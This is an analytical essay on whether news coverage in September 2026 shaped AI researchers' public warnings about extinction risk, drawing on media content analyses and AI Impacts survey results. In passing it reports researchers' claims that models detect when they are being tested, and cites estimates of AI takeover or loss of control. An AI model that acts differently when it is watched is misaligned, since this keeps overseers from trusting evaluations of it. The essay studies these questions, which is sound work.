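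A very large audience on X had seen Coxon's warning before Anderson Cooper interviewed him on CNN on Wednesday night. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by MPR News, that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. By Wednesday evening the resignation post had over 115 million views, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, though one person can view a post several times.

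Most of the coverage of Coxon had not yet been published, so Hubinger cannot have been reacting to it. He had read Coxon's post, since he quoted it. If anything prompted him that evening, it was a colleague on social media, although Stanciuc called his statement "unprompted". Influence from a colleague is different from influence from the press, even if a survey taken a month later might record both in the same way.

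Once the press took up the story, it shaped how the warnings looked. In its headline, Zeteo said nine experts were warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon", but one of them, Wolfe, had written that he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction. Coxon supplied some vivid material himself. Researchers had complained in 2015 about reporters who illustrated AI stories with the Terminator, but in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough..."*, Coxon said that the development of AI did not look very different from the film.

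### Old views and new estimates

If an expert repeated an existing view to a larger audience, the press was reporting it. A new view, or a much higher estimate, needs another explanation. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each speaker had said before September.

Amodei had worried about AI risk for years before 2026. Chivers notes that he and Christiano worked together on an influential AI safety paper in 2016, and as head of Anthropic he signed the 2023 extinction statement. A campaign leaflet called *AI Safety Briefing* quotes him giving a "10 to 25 per cent chance of civilizational catastrophe", but doesn't date the quote. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and might lack the maturity to use it. He also warned against "doomerism" and complained that sensationalist social media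 accounts had promoted some of the least sensible voices in 2023 and 2024.

In July Amodei signed a request for tools that would make it possible to slow down. In a September essay he went further and called on the industry to slow down, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. He had also signed the 2023 statement, so his concern had long been public.

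Hubinger's case is less clear. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which he co-wrote in 2019, describes how a trained AI system might come to pursue aims its designers did not intend, so the worry was not new to him. His wording in September ("we really do earnestly believe") also suggests a settled opinion, and he probably didn't work out a ten-year extinction risk from scratch in 83 minutes. But SecureWorld quotes him as saying that AI's ability to improve itself was "happening faster than we thought", which suggests that his opinion had recently changed. He considered the risk from current models low. Without an earlier figure from him, nobody can tell whether "more than 10%" was an increase.

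The same is true of Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". He said this in a series of video testimonials that the non-profit Palisade Research collected. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who also took part, told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast", which is a belief about the danger. He added that it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct", which is about what experts are willing to say.

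Much of what happened in September looks like people becoming more willing to speak. Zeteo's writers observed that company staff replied to Coxon as if they had long known of the dangers but held back from saying so. Wolfe spoke up without having an extinction estimate. Staff in the Palisade videos said that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, which would give a worried employee a reason to keep quiet. Hubinger's reply may have made speaking up easier for others, because a senior manager had now said the same thing in public and still had a job.

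The best evidence of a changed belief comes from Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led alignment work at OpenAI. On 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put it at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and said these were subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. Chivers described him as a longstanding believer in gradual, safe progress, but in a 2023 blog post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano had already put the total probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. The change in September was in how soon he thought it might happen.

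Chivers's headline presented Christiano and others as reaffirming Coxon's warning. But Christiano did not mention Coxon in his statement, which he wrote to explain why he was joining the board. He attributed his view to the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He also wrote that recent incidents had shown misaligned behaviour to be more than a theoretical possibility, and he cited Pachocki's post with approval. The press combined two separate statements into one story because they came out within a day of each other.

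Ten weeks later Christiano sounded more worried. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported an interview in which he said the risk over the next year was "looking more like" 10% than 1%. In the same interview, recorded in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

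A ten-week gap cannot explain a rise from 4% to 10%. Christiano's September figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so moving a one-year window forward by ten weeks should add less than half a percentage point. The headline may still exaggerate the change. As a ratio, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%, so Christiano could have said the same thing in September.

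Christiano attributed the change to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding about Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. Neither reason involves news coverage. In the meantime, he had also joined the safety committee of OpenAI's board, where he could have learned things the public did not know, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

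### The critics' reading

Bode thinks that baseless comments by chief executives and the "vibes" of a single junior employee drove the entire news cycle. He says journalists went along with it because doomsday stories attract clicks without challenging anyone powerful. Philip Ball allows for more sincerity, suspecting that technology companies have come to believe their own publicity.

The critics have some good evidence. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, said that technology companies had a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in September while calling for restraint. The July statement also required little of its signatories, since it called for government action and left the companies free to carry on. This is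 consistent with Bode's suspicion that the industry wants laws that will protect it from competitors.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) made the reasonable complaint that journalists hear "10%" from someone with "alignment science" in their job title and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. A personal guess can gain authority this way without anyone misquoting it. But at least one reporter saw the problem, since Stanciuc had told readers within hours that Hubinger's figure was personal.

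Other journalists were openly sceptical. Two days after the resignation, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not explained what anyone was supposed to do about the threat. By 19 September, journalists were also covering the debate itself. On the Media's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* examined what its producers called a "feverish" argument. Bode is right that many outlets treated Coxon generously, but the coverage was not uniform.

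The worry did not start with one man's resignation, since more than a thousand employees had signed a statement six weeks earlier. This counts against Bode's account, but only in part. The signatories were worried about losing control of automated AI research, and signing did not commit them to Coxon's much stronger claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

A second reply is that some people spoke against their own interests. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. His sacrifice was real but limited, since he still owned shares in OpenAI and Bode believes he had already made a small fortune.

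The content of the staff's statements matters more than their holdings. A claim that AI is powerful enough to end the world can make the companies that build it look impressive. The advertising value is much less obvious in Coxon's claim that neither company was acting responsibly, or in Hubinger's that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Irving likewise accused the companies of overstating how far competition prevents them from slowing down, and remarks like these invite regulation. Anthropic also planned to warn prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of what its executives believe, because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger before selling shares.

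Four days after Bode wrote that nobody was really slowing down, OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than the ones it had just released. Holding back a model for publicity would be expensive, though the announcement does not prove that OpenAI's executives are frightened.

The dates weaken the critics' claims about the press more than their claims about the companies. Hubinger and Wolfe had spoken before most newsrooms had written about Coxon, and the July statement came earlier still, so September's coverage did not create the alarm among staff. The companies could have created it earlier, since people who spend years inside a firm absorb its beliefs, and Anthropic had already set out the argument in its June research. Bode himself attributes Coxon's decision to the summer's hacks.

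### A common cause with a head start

The sequence also weakens the idea that coverage of Coxon persuaded the experts who first backed him. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of earlier coverage, because Coxon and Hubinger had lived through weeks of stories about the Hugging Face breach. Hajdari (2026) also linked the resignation to a new push in Congress to ban superintelligent AI, and such news could have made researchers feel that speaking up would achieve something.

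The same events may have influenced both researchers and the press, which would fit the dates at least as well. Coxon told Mills that the danger had been evident in the summer's cyber incidents, and that models were becoming harder to monitor. His example was models that detect when they are being tested, which he said had become "just a daily fact" of working with them. Journalists covered the same incidents because they were news. In the six days to 8 September, researchers and reporters also had to absorb a major new model, an automated research intern and a mathematical proof that would have made headlines in any year. If a researcher was more frightened on 9 September than on 2 September, we cannot tell from the dates which of these was responsible.

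Company staff also often learn about new systems first. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that recent internal breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

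Suppose an unreleased model alarms employees in August and the company announces it in September. The employees' opinions will change before the coverage appears, even if neither affects the other. A timeline would seem to show experts influencing the press, when both were responding to the same model and the experts had seen it earlier.

The November report shows how hard it is to tell whether coverage shaped opinion or only reported it. The sources' fears may have existed for months before Mills collected them, but by then the sources had also been exposed to eleven weeks of heavy coverage. Anonymity may have made them more candid, but people who agree to talk to a reporter about internal debates are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. "Many employees" could mean a large majority or a vocal few.

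Coxon had claimed that executives were privately more frightened than they sounded in the press, but several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. Some feared that their leaders would put profits first. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. These employees and executives are not a representative sample of the field, and most AI researchers work at neither company. A survey of AI researchers that autumn reached a much wider group.

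## Whom the press quotes and how closely it matches the field

The September 2026 stories relied heavily on employees of a few AI companies and on a handful of famous scientists. Whether the press was only reporting expert opinion depends partly on whom else reporters could have quoted. Communication researchers have studied this by counting what newspapers print about AI, although *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large studies of this kind are still fairly scarce.

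### How researchers measure coverage

The usual method is content analysis, which turns text into counts. Researchers search an archive for keywords and discard articles that mention the subject only in passing. They then define the topics and types of source to count, and coders apply those definitions to each article. To check that the definitions are clear, two or more coders label some of the same material independently. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If coders disagree on 10% of articles and random labelling would make them disagree on 50%, alpha is 0.8.

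The rules for counting can change the result a good deal. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had commissioned the AAAI panel, collected more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They extracted about 8,000 paragraphs on AI and paid three online workers to mark the hopes and concerns in each. They then checked by hand the paragraphs that at least one worker had marked as about military uses of AI. Among these, requiring two votes out of three gave no false labels but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Accepting a single vote caught all of them, but about one label in five was wrong. Fast and Horvitz accepted a single vote because some concerns were so rare, and loss of control over AI still came up only 231 times in thirty years.

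They found that the Times ran two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Coverage of all kinds rose sharply in late 2009, after the revival of neural networks and Markoff's front-page story on the AAAI panel.

Fast and Horvitz quote the opening of that story as an example of fear of losing control, although the panel generally discounted superintelligence. A count of paragraphs can therefore include a worry that most of the scientists in the article rejected.

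### How often extinction comes up

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, leading American newspapers hardly mentioned human extinction when they covered AI. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Agreement between coders, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.8. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and often appeared because someone was criticising them as hype.

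The largest count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that reported some harm from AI. Of these, 50.6% mentioned harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal harms, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, which is under 3% of the full set.

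Those percentages are less precise than they look. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,060 harms (alpha was 0.97), but a language model, GPT-4o, labelled the rest. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds), averaged 0.60 out of 1 across all the categories. Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases, and in some of those more than a third of its labels did not match the human coders'. Paywalls and dead links also kept them from reading nearly three quarters of the articles they wanted, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

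The same team's second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered six countries and had more reliable machine labels, with an F1 score of 0.90. However, it used a broader category that combines extinction with ordinary unreliability, so the labels no longer show how often extinction came up. About 20% of American articles on AI's harms fell into that category. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones tended to write about AI annihilating humankind.

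Coverage became more anxious after ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to detect language that evokes particular situations, and found that the share evoking danger rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%. Articles also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying what the risks were, so a reader could take the phrase to mean anything from biased hiring software to extinction. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil were more critical of AI between 2020 and 2023 than people had assumed.

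Complaints that the press was obsessed with doom are based mostly on coverage from early 2023. Freethink cites an analysis of British headlines from those months that found only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. Yet Nielsen describes a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an emphasis on economics. Both findings can be right, because headlines are more dramatic than their articles and the months after ChatGPT's release were unusual.

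It is hard to say whether 7% is too much or too little. In one survey, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, but an article can mention several harms without treating any as the main one. The general tone of press coverage before 2023 may have been fairly close to academic opinion. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short scenarios about AI from a list of 71. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, so newspapers that critics call too rosy may have been passing on what academics thought.

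The differences between outlets are harder to explain if the press only reports expert opinion. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harm and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned it most often, and African outlets least. Nielsen also cites a comparison of British, Chinese and Indian coverage from 2011 to 2022, which found that debates about AI tended to reflect each country's own priorities, hopes and fears. AI research is international, and left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers can interview the same experts, so at least some of the variation must come from editors, readers and national politics.

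### Who gets quoted

Company sources dominate the coverage in several countries. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examines eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge reached a similar conclusion about the press in Canada, where the government had committed more than $1 billion to AI, in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (2023). The full French-language report, *Entraîner l'actualité* by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, covers 2012 to 2021. Barakat's *Selective Perspectives* analyzes The New York Times' coverage after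 ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* reports a sample from January to March 2024.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Company people | Academics and other outside experts | Activists or civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen, six British outlets | Share of sources | 33% | 17% | Not given |
| Vicsek and colleagues, three US newspapers | Share of articles citing at least one | 75% | 64% | 4% |
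| Barakat, The New York Times | Share of people quoted | 67% | Not given | 6% |

The rows are not directly comparable because an article that quotes one executive and five professors counts once in each column of the second row. They also don't show which experts the reporters passed over, which would require a list of the people who were available.

Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, used Google Scholar profiles to list the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then counted how often each appeared in 34 British and 80 American outlets between 1980 and 2019. Ten people received 77% of the British mentions and another ten received 70% of the American ones, although each group had less than a tenth of its country's citations. The ten most cited scholars received 7.5% of mentions in Britain and 3.6%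 in the United States. More than half of the people on each list never appeared, and a statistical model showed no relationship between citations and mentions.

Ties to industry predicted press attention much better. Only 20 of the British scholars and 29 of the Americans had such ties, but they received 57% and 72% of the mentions, respectively. In the model, an industry tie was associated with an estimated 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though the margin of error is large.

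Journalists told Brennen and colleagues that finding a new source takes time and may not produce a usable quotation, so they go back to people who respond quickly and speak well. Technology companies also have large press offices, and one reporter estimated receiving an email about AI every day. A tabloid reporter admitted to reworking quotations from other people's articles. A single interview can therefore appear in many stories, and readers may mistake one researcher's opinion for a common one.

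None of this shows who speaks about extinction, and the best evidence on that comes from Sweden. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. They classed 31 as about short-term risk and 11 as about long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential dangers. The other 32 made no central argument about risk.

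Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and people with ties to industry helped write the other three. Politicians and non-profit groups wrote none. Computer science was the most common discipline among the academic authors, but no computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. The long-term pieces came mostly from economists, philosophers and a single mathematician, who wrote four of them.

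The sample is small, and Bruinsma and colleagues divided the pieces among three coders, so there is no check on whether the coders would have agreed. One team member, Moa Johansson, had co-written a piece whose title translates as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems", though another member coded it. Opinion pages also depend on who chooses to write. Swedish computer scientists may not have feared extinction, may have feared it but kept quiet, or may have submitted articles that editors rejected.

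In Sweden the warnings came largely from people outside computer science, while in September 2026 many came from people who build AI systems. Part of the apparent change in "expert opinion" may therefore be a change in who was speaking.

### Accurate quotations and a misleading picture

A newspaper can quote everyone correctly and still misrepresent a field, most obviously by choosing the most alarmed or most famous people in it. Suppose that in the imaginary field of 1,000 researchers, 20 of the 300 who are worried think extinction is more likely than not. A reporter who wants a striking quotation will go to those 20. Professional habits also lead reporters toward alarmed sources. Ryan Heath, then a reporter at Axios, told Freethink that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody accountable, and that accountability is a large part of what news is for.

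Critics of the September coverage made related complaints. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, wrote that journalists had repeated insiders' estimates of 10%, 20% or 30% and seldom asked for evidence. Ball added that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Bode made the more serious charge that reporters had told the public that software had gained human-level awareness. If they did, that was misreporting and had little to do with whom they quoted. None of the content analyses above covers September 2026, so these complaints can't be checked against a count.

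Reporters can also mislead by giving equal space to camps of unequal size. If a reporter quotes one worried researcher and one unworried one, the worried 30% of the imaginary field gets half the article. If 70% were worried, the same habit would favour the sceptics. To tell which happens with AI, we would need to know the real split, and survey estimates of it depend heavily on the question asked.

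Canadian readers may have seen too little disagreement about AI for false balance to be much of a problem. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge argue in *Freezing out* that established news outlets usually leave out the controversies in research and policy debates about AI.

Reporters can also present company leaders as neutral experts. Barakat found that The New York Times often called people in the industry "experts" and people elsewhere "outside experts". It typically cast the outsiders as critics or sceptics, regardless of what they had said.

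An article's tone correlates with whom it quotes. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of the 52 articles citing only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion were mainly positive, compared with 12% of the 41 articles citing nobody with a stake. The choice of sources may not explain the whole gap, since the launch of a useful product is good news and also leads reporters to its makers. Of the 32 articles citing former employees, 56% were mainly negative, compared with 30% of articles citing people still at the company.

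These figures help explain the 2026 coverage. For years, reliance on company sources coincided with optimistic stories about AI. By September 2026, many company researchers were frightened, or said they were. Reporters who kept calling the same companies would have written much more alarming articles even if the thousands of AI researchers who work elsewhere had not changed their minds.

### The argument about a small network

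Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches media coverage of technology, argues in Freethink that the problem extends beyond reporters' habits because two overlapping movements supply most of the story about AI and extinction. Rationalists, who gather mainly on the online forum LessWrong, try to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists try to direct money and effort where they will do the most good, and many came to believe that this meant preventing an AI catastrophe.

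Weiss-Blatt attributes hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI to three donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who has since been convicted of crimes. She says journalists rarely mention these connections. She wants them to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work.

When nine experts who share teachers, friends and funders give similar odds of extinction, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from nine strangers. Oliver Habryka, the head of LessWrong, has claimed that a substantial fraction of Anthropic's leadership reads the forum or writes on it. Coxon, Hubinger, Wang and Thomas all worked at Anthropic, so their agreement in September may partly reflect a shared intellectual background. But people from one circle can still be right, and employees of an AI company also see evidence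 that outsiders do not.

People usually reply that eminent scientists who don't need the network's money or approval, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, share the concern. The concern is also older than the network, as Donald Michie's 1973 poll shows.

The reply is a strong answer to the claim that the network invented the fear, but a weaker one to the claim that the network made it prominent, since Hinton and Bengio could have encountered the network's arguments without taking its money. Two other eminent scientists, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, were also less detached than they looked, since they were already advising a centre devoted to existential risk when they published their 2014 warning.

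In a book about the rationalists, the journalist Tom Chivers credited them with getting people to take seriously a niche idea close to science fiction. Both sides could accept that description, but Weiss-Blatt would call it successful promotion, and the rationalists would say they won people over with a good argument. Counting sources could show how much the press depends on the network, though it could not settle that disagreement. Researchers would need to record whether each expert quoted on extinction had worked for or taken money from one of these organisations, which none of the studies described here did.

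### Why these counts do not measure an effect on experts

All of these researchers studied articles, and none asked AI scientists what they had read or whether it had changed their minds. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on their labelled newspaper paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where worry about loss of control followed a trend similar to the newspaper's. But few Reddit users are AI researchers, and the users may have been following the press, or both may have been reacting to the same films and technical advances.

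The most direct hints come from the interviews that Brennen and colleagues conducted alongside their counts. Kate Devlin of King's College London said she speaks in public partly to correct the impression that media coverage gives. Michael Wooldridge, who headed Oxford's computer science department, had come to see commentary on AI as part of his role. Coverage clearly affected what Devlin did, but it led her to argue against the press.

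Brennen and colleagues' main finding is that scholars with industry ties get more press, but they also suggest that technology companies may prefer to hire scholars who are already well known. If so, press attention affects where researchers work, and through that what they know, whom they talk to and what they feel free to say. The study gives only a total for each scholar over four decades, so it cannot show whether the fame or the job came first.

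## Surveys of AI researchers before and after heavy coverage

Finding out whether researchers changed their minds requires surveying them, preferably before and after a wave of coverage, because article counts show only what the press printed. The research group AI Impacts came closest to doing this. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and it repeated several of its questions. The 2022 round closed in early August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 round took place in October, after the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement.

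### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field dates | May to June | June to August | October |
| People asked | 1,634 authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | About 4,270 authors from the same two | About 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15% of those the emails reached) |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
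| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | About half | 69% | 70% |

For the long-run question, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Müller and Bostrom had used a very similar question.

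In 2022 AI Impacts added a blunter question, asking for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. The 2023 mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the 1,321 researchers who answered this question in 2023 gave answers ranging from 0% to 100%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, but their answers are not an independent check on the researchers' because the models were trained on what people have written.

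In late 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds, Baobao Zhang and colleagues sent a survey to people who had answered in 2016 and to researchers who had not. The respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2060, as cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Their median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in any AI Impacts round. No obvious event explains the dip, so it gives some idea of how much these figures can vary on their own.

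### Timelines moved and the risk estimate did not

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task 13 years sooner than those surveyed in 2022 did. That forecast had shifted by one year over the previous six. The forecast for full automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. But the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change.

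Researchers changed their forecasts of the pace of AI progress, but their estimates of extinction risk did not rise. Those estimates should have risen if the stories of 2023 had persuaded a large part of the field that AI might kill everyone. Researchers had an obvious reason to revise their forecasts of progress, because they had spent most of a year using ChatGPT and then GPT-4. This fits persuasion by the press less well than a common cause, in which the new models changed researchers' timelines and also gave journalists something to write about.

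One would expect press coverage to sway researchers more about extinction, where they have much less to go on, than about the speed of progress, which they can judge for themselves. Their timelines shortened without a similar shift in their views on extinction, so press excitement about chatbots is a possible but weak explanation for the shorter timelines.

The figures are also consistent with journalists having only changed their sources. In 2022, before the wave of coverage, 48% of respondents already gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. Reporters who sought out worried AI researchers in 2023 could have found hundreds of them a year earlier.

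The last row of the table is the closest these surveys come to measuring agenda-setting. The share of researchers who wanted safety research to have more priority rose by about twenty points between 2016 and 2022, then by one point between 2022 and October 2023, when the subject received its heaviest coverage up to that time. However, AI Impacts asked whether society should prioritise this research more than it currently did. Governments and companies were giving safety far more attention by October 2023, so a researcher who still answered "more" may have wanted it to have a much higher priority than they did in 2022.

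The median can also stay the same while many researchers change their estimates, because people answer in round numbers. Suppose 450 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 1% or less, 200 say 5%, and 350 say 10% or more. Then 149 of the 200 who said 5% could double their estimate to 10%, and the median would still be 5%.

Alarming coverage could also have pushed estimates up while the experience of using a polite, mostly obedient chatbot pushed them down, leaving little net change. And 2022 was an imperfect baseline because researchers had already seen the headlines of 2014 and 2015. Anyone whom Hawking or Musk persuaded then would have counted as worried in every round. Still, the surveys make it unlikely that the 2023 wave of coverage caused a large, lasting rise in the typical researcher's estimate.

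### How wording changes the answer

The two forecasts about automation depended heavily on phrasing. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but to be able to do every job only by 2116, even though the first ability should imply the second. AI Impacts had randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the 69-year gap came from the wording and not from who was answering.

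In 2023 AI Impacts also gave some respondents a narrower version of the direct question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. But the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. The vivid wording about losing control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. A third version, limited to the next hundred years, got a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

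A journalist comparing 5% from one year with 10% from the next could therefore report that fear among experts had doubled, when the only change was a clause added to the question. The median answer to the control question was also 10% in 2022. Fewer than 200 of that survey's 738 respondents answered it, because each person saw only some of the questions.

Agreement with general statements is equally hard to interpret. Field asked respondents to rate nine of them; 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that it gets too much of the wrong kind. But a headline reporting only the 77% would give readers the opposite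 impression of the survey from one reporting only the 43%.

### Objections to the surveys, and some answers

Critics have accused AI Impacts of building its conclusions into its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI and one of the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions, complaining that many were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In his view, asking people to estimate the risk of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat.

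O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that a probability reveals very little about how varied and uncertain their views are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

The point about diversity seems to me a misreading of the results, since answers ranging from 0% to 100% are about as diverse as they can be.

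A single number doesn't show how unsure each respondent is. An answer of "5%" may be anything from a considered estimate to a vague guess that the outcome is unlikely.

AI Impacts has responded to some of these criticisms. Its team wrote that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill, and that their predictions are one piece of evidence rather than a reliable guide to the truth. This concedes much of the complaint about privileged access. The team also told invitees little about the survey's contents in advance, so that who opened it would not depend on interest in extinction. That precaution does not address the loss of people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and left. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, published a longer defence of the methods in 2024, and O'Donovan and colleagues refer readers to it.

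A biased question distorts a comparison over time less than it distorts any single result. If the wording adds three points to everyone's estimate in both 2022 and 2023, the measured change between the rounds is still correct. But the comparison becomes unreliable if the bias changes between rounds. A question about human extinction may have seemed eccentric to many researchers in 2022. By late 2023 they had seen the idea on magazine covers, and the same wording may have affected them differently.

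A change in who answers a survey can look like a change of opinion. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 researchers in a field are worried about AI risk, and 20% of them answer a survey, compared with 10% of the rest. The survey gets 60 worried replies and 70 others, so 46% of respondents are worried. A year later, after a run of frightening headlines, the worried researchers find the subject more pressing and 30% of them reply, while the response rate among the rest stays the same. The worried share of respondents rises to 56% (90 of 160), even though nobody has changed their mind.

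Changing who is surveyed can hide a real shift in opinion as easily as it can create a false one. The first two AI Impacts rounds sampled researchers from two machine learning conferences, while the third added four more conferences and journals. Suppose the share of worried researchers at the original two had risen from 30% to 40%, but half of the new sample came from venues where the share was 20%. The overall share would have stayed at 30%. The field was also growing quickly, and many 2023 respondents had not yet published anything in 2015, the publication year AI Impacts used for its first sample.

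Asking the same people again removes most of this problem. A Delphi study does this within a single project by having experts answer, showing them a summary of the group's answers, and then having them answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method with 272 international experts. But participants who change their minds have usually just seen what the other experts think, so the method is poorly suited to detecting the influence of the press.

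### Three per cent

The survey most often quoted against the AI Impacts figures is by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL). When they asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" as an open question, only about 3% gave an answer about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues contrast this with how prominent such risks are in the media and in policy, and conclude that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate.

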